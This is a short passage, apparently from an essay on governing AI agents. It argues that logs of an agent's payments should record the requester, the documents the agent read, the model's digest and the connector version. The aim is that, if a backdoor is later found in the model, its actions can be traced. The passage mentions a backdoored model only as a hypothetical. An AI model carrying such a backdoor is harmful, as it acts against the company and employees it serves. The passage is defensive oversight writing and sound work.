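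A good log would limit the consequences. For each payment, it should record the requester, the documents the agent had read, the model's digest and the version of the connector. Koch proposes a similar inventory of the models, tools and data behind each piece of an agent's work. If researchers later found a backdoor in the model, the company could search for every payment the model had made and ask the employees which ones they had requested. With only the model's provenance, the company would know that it had run a bad model but not what the model had done, and a list of payments alone would not show which ones to suspect.
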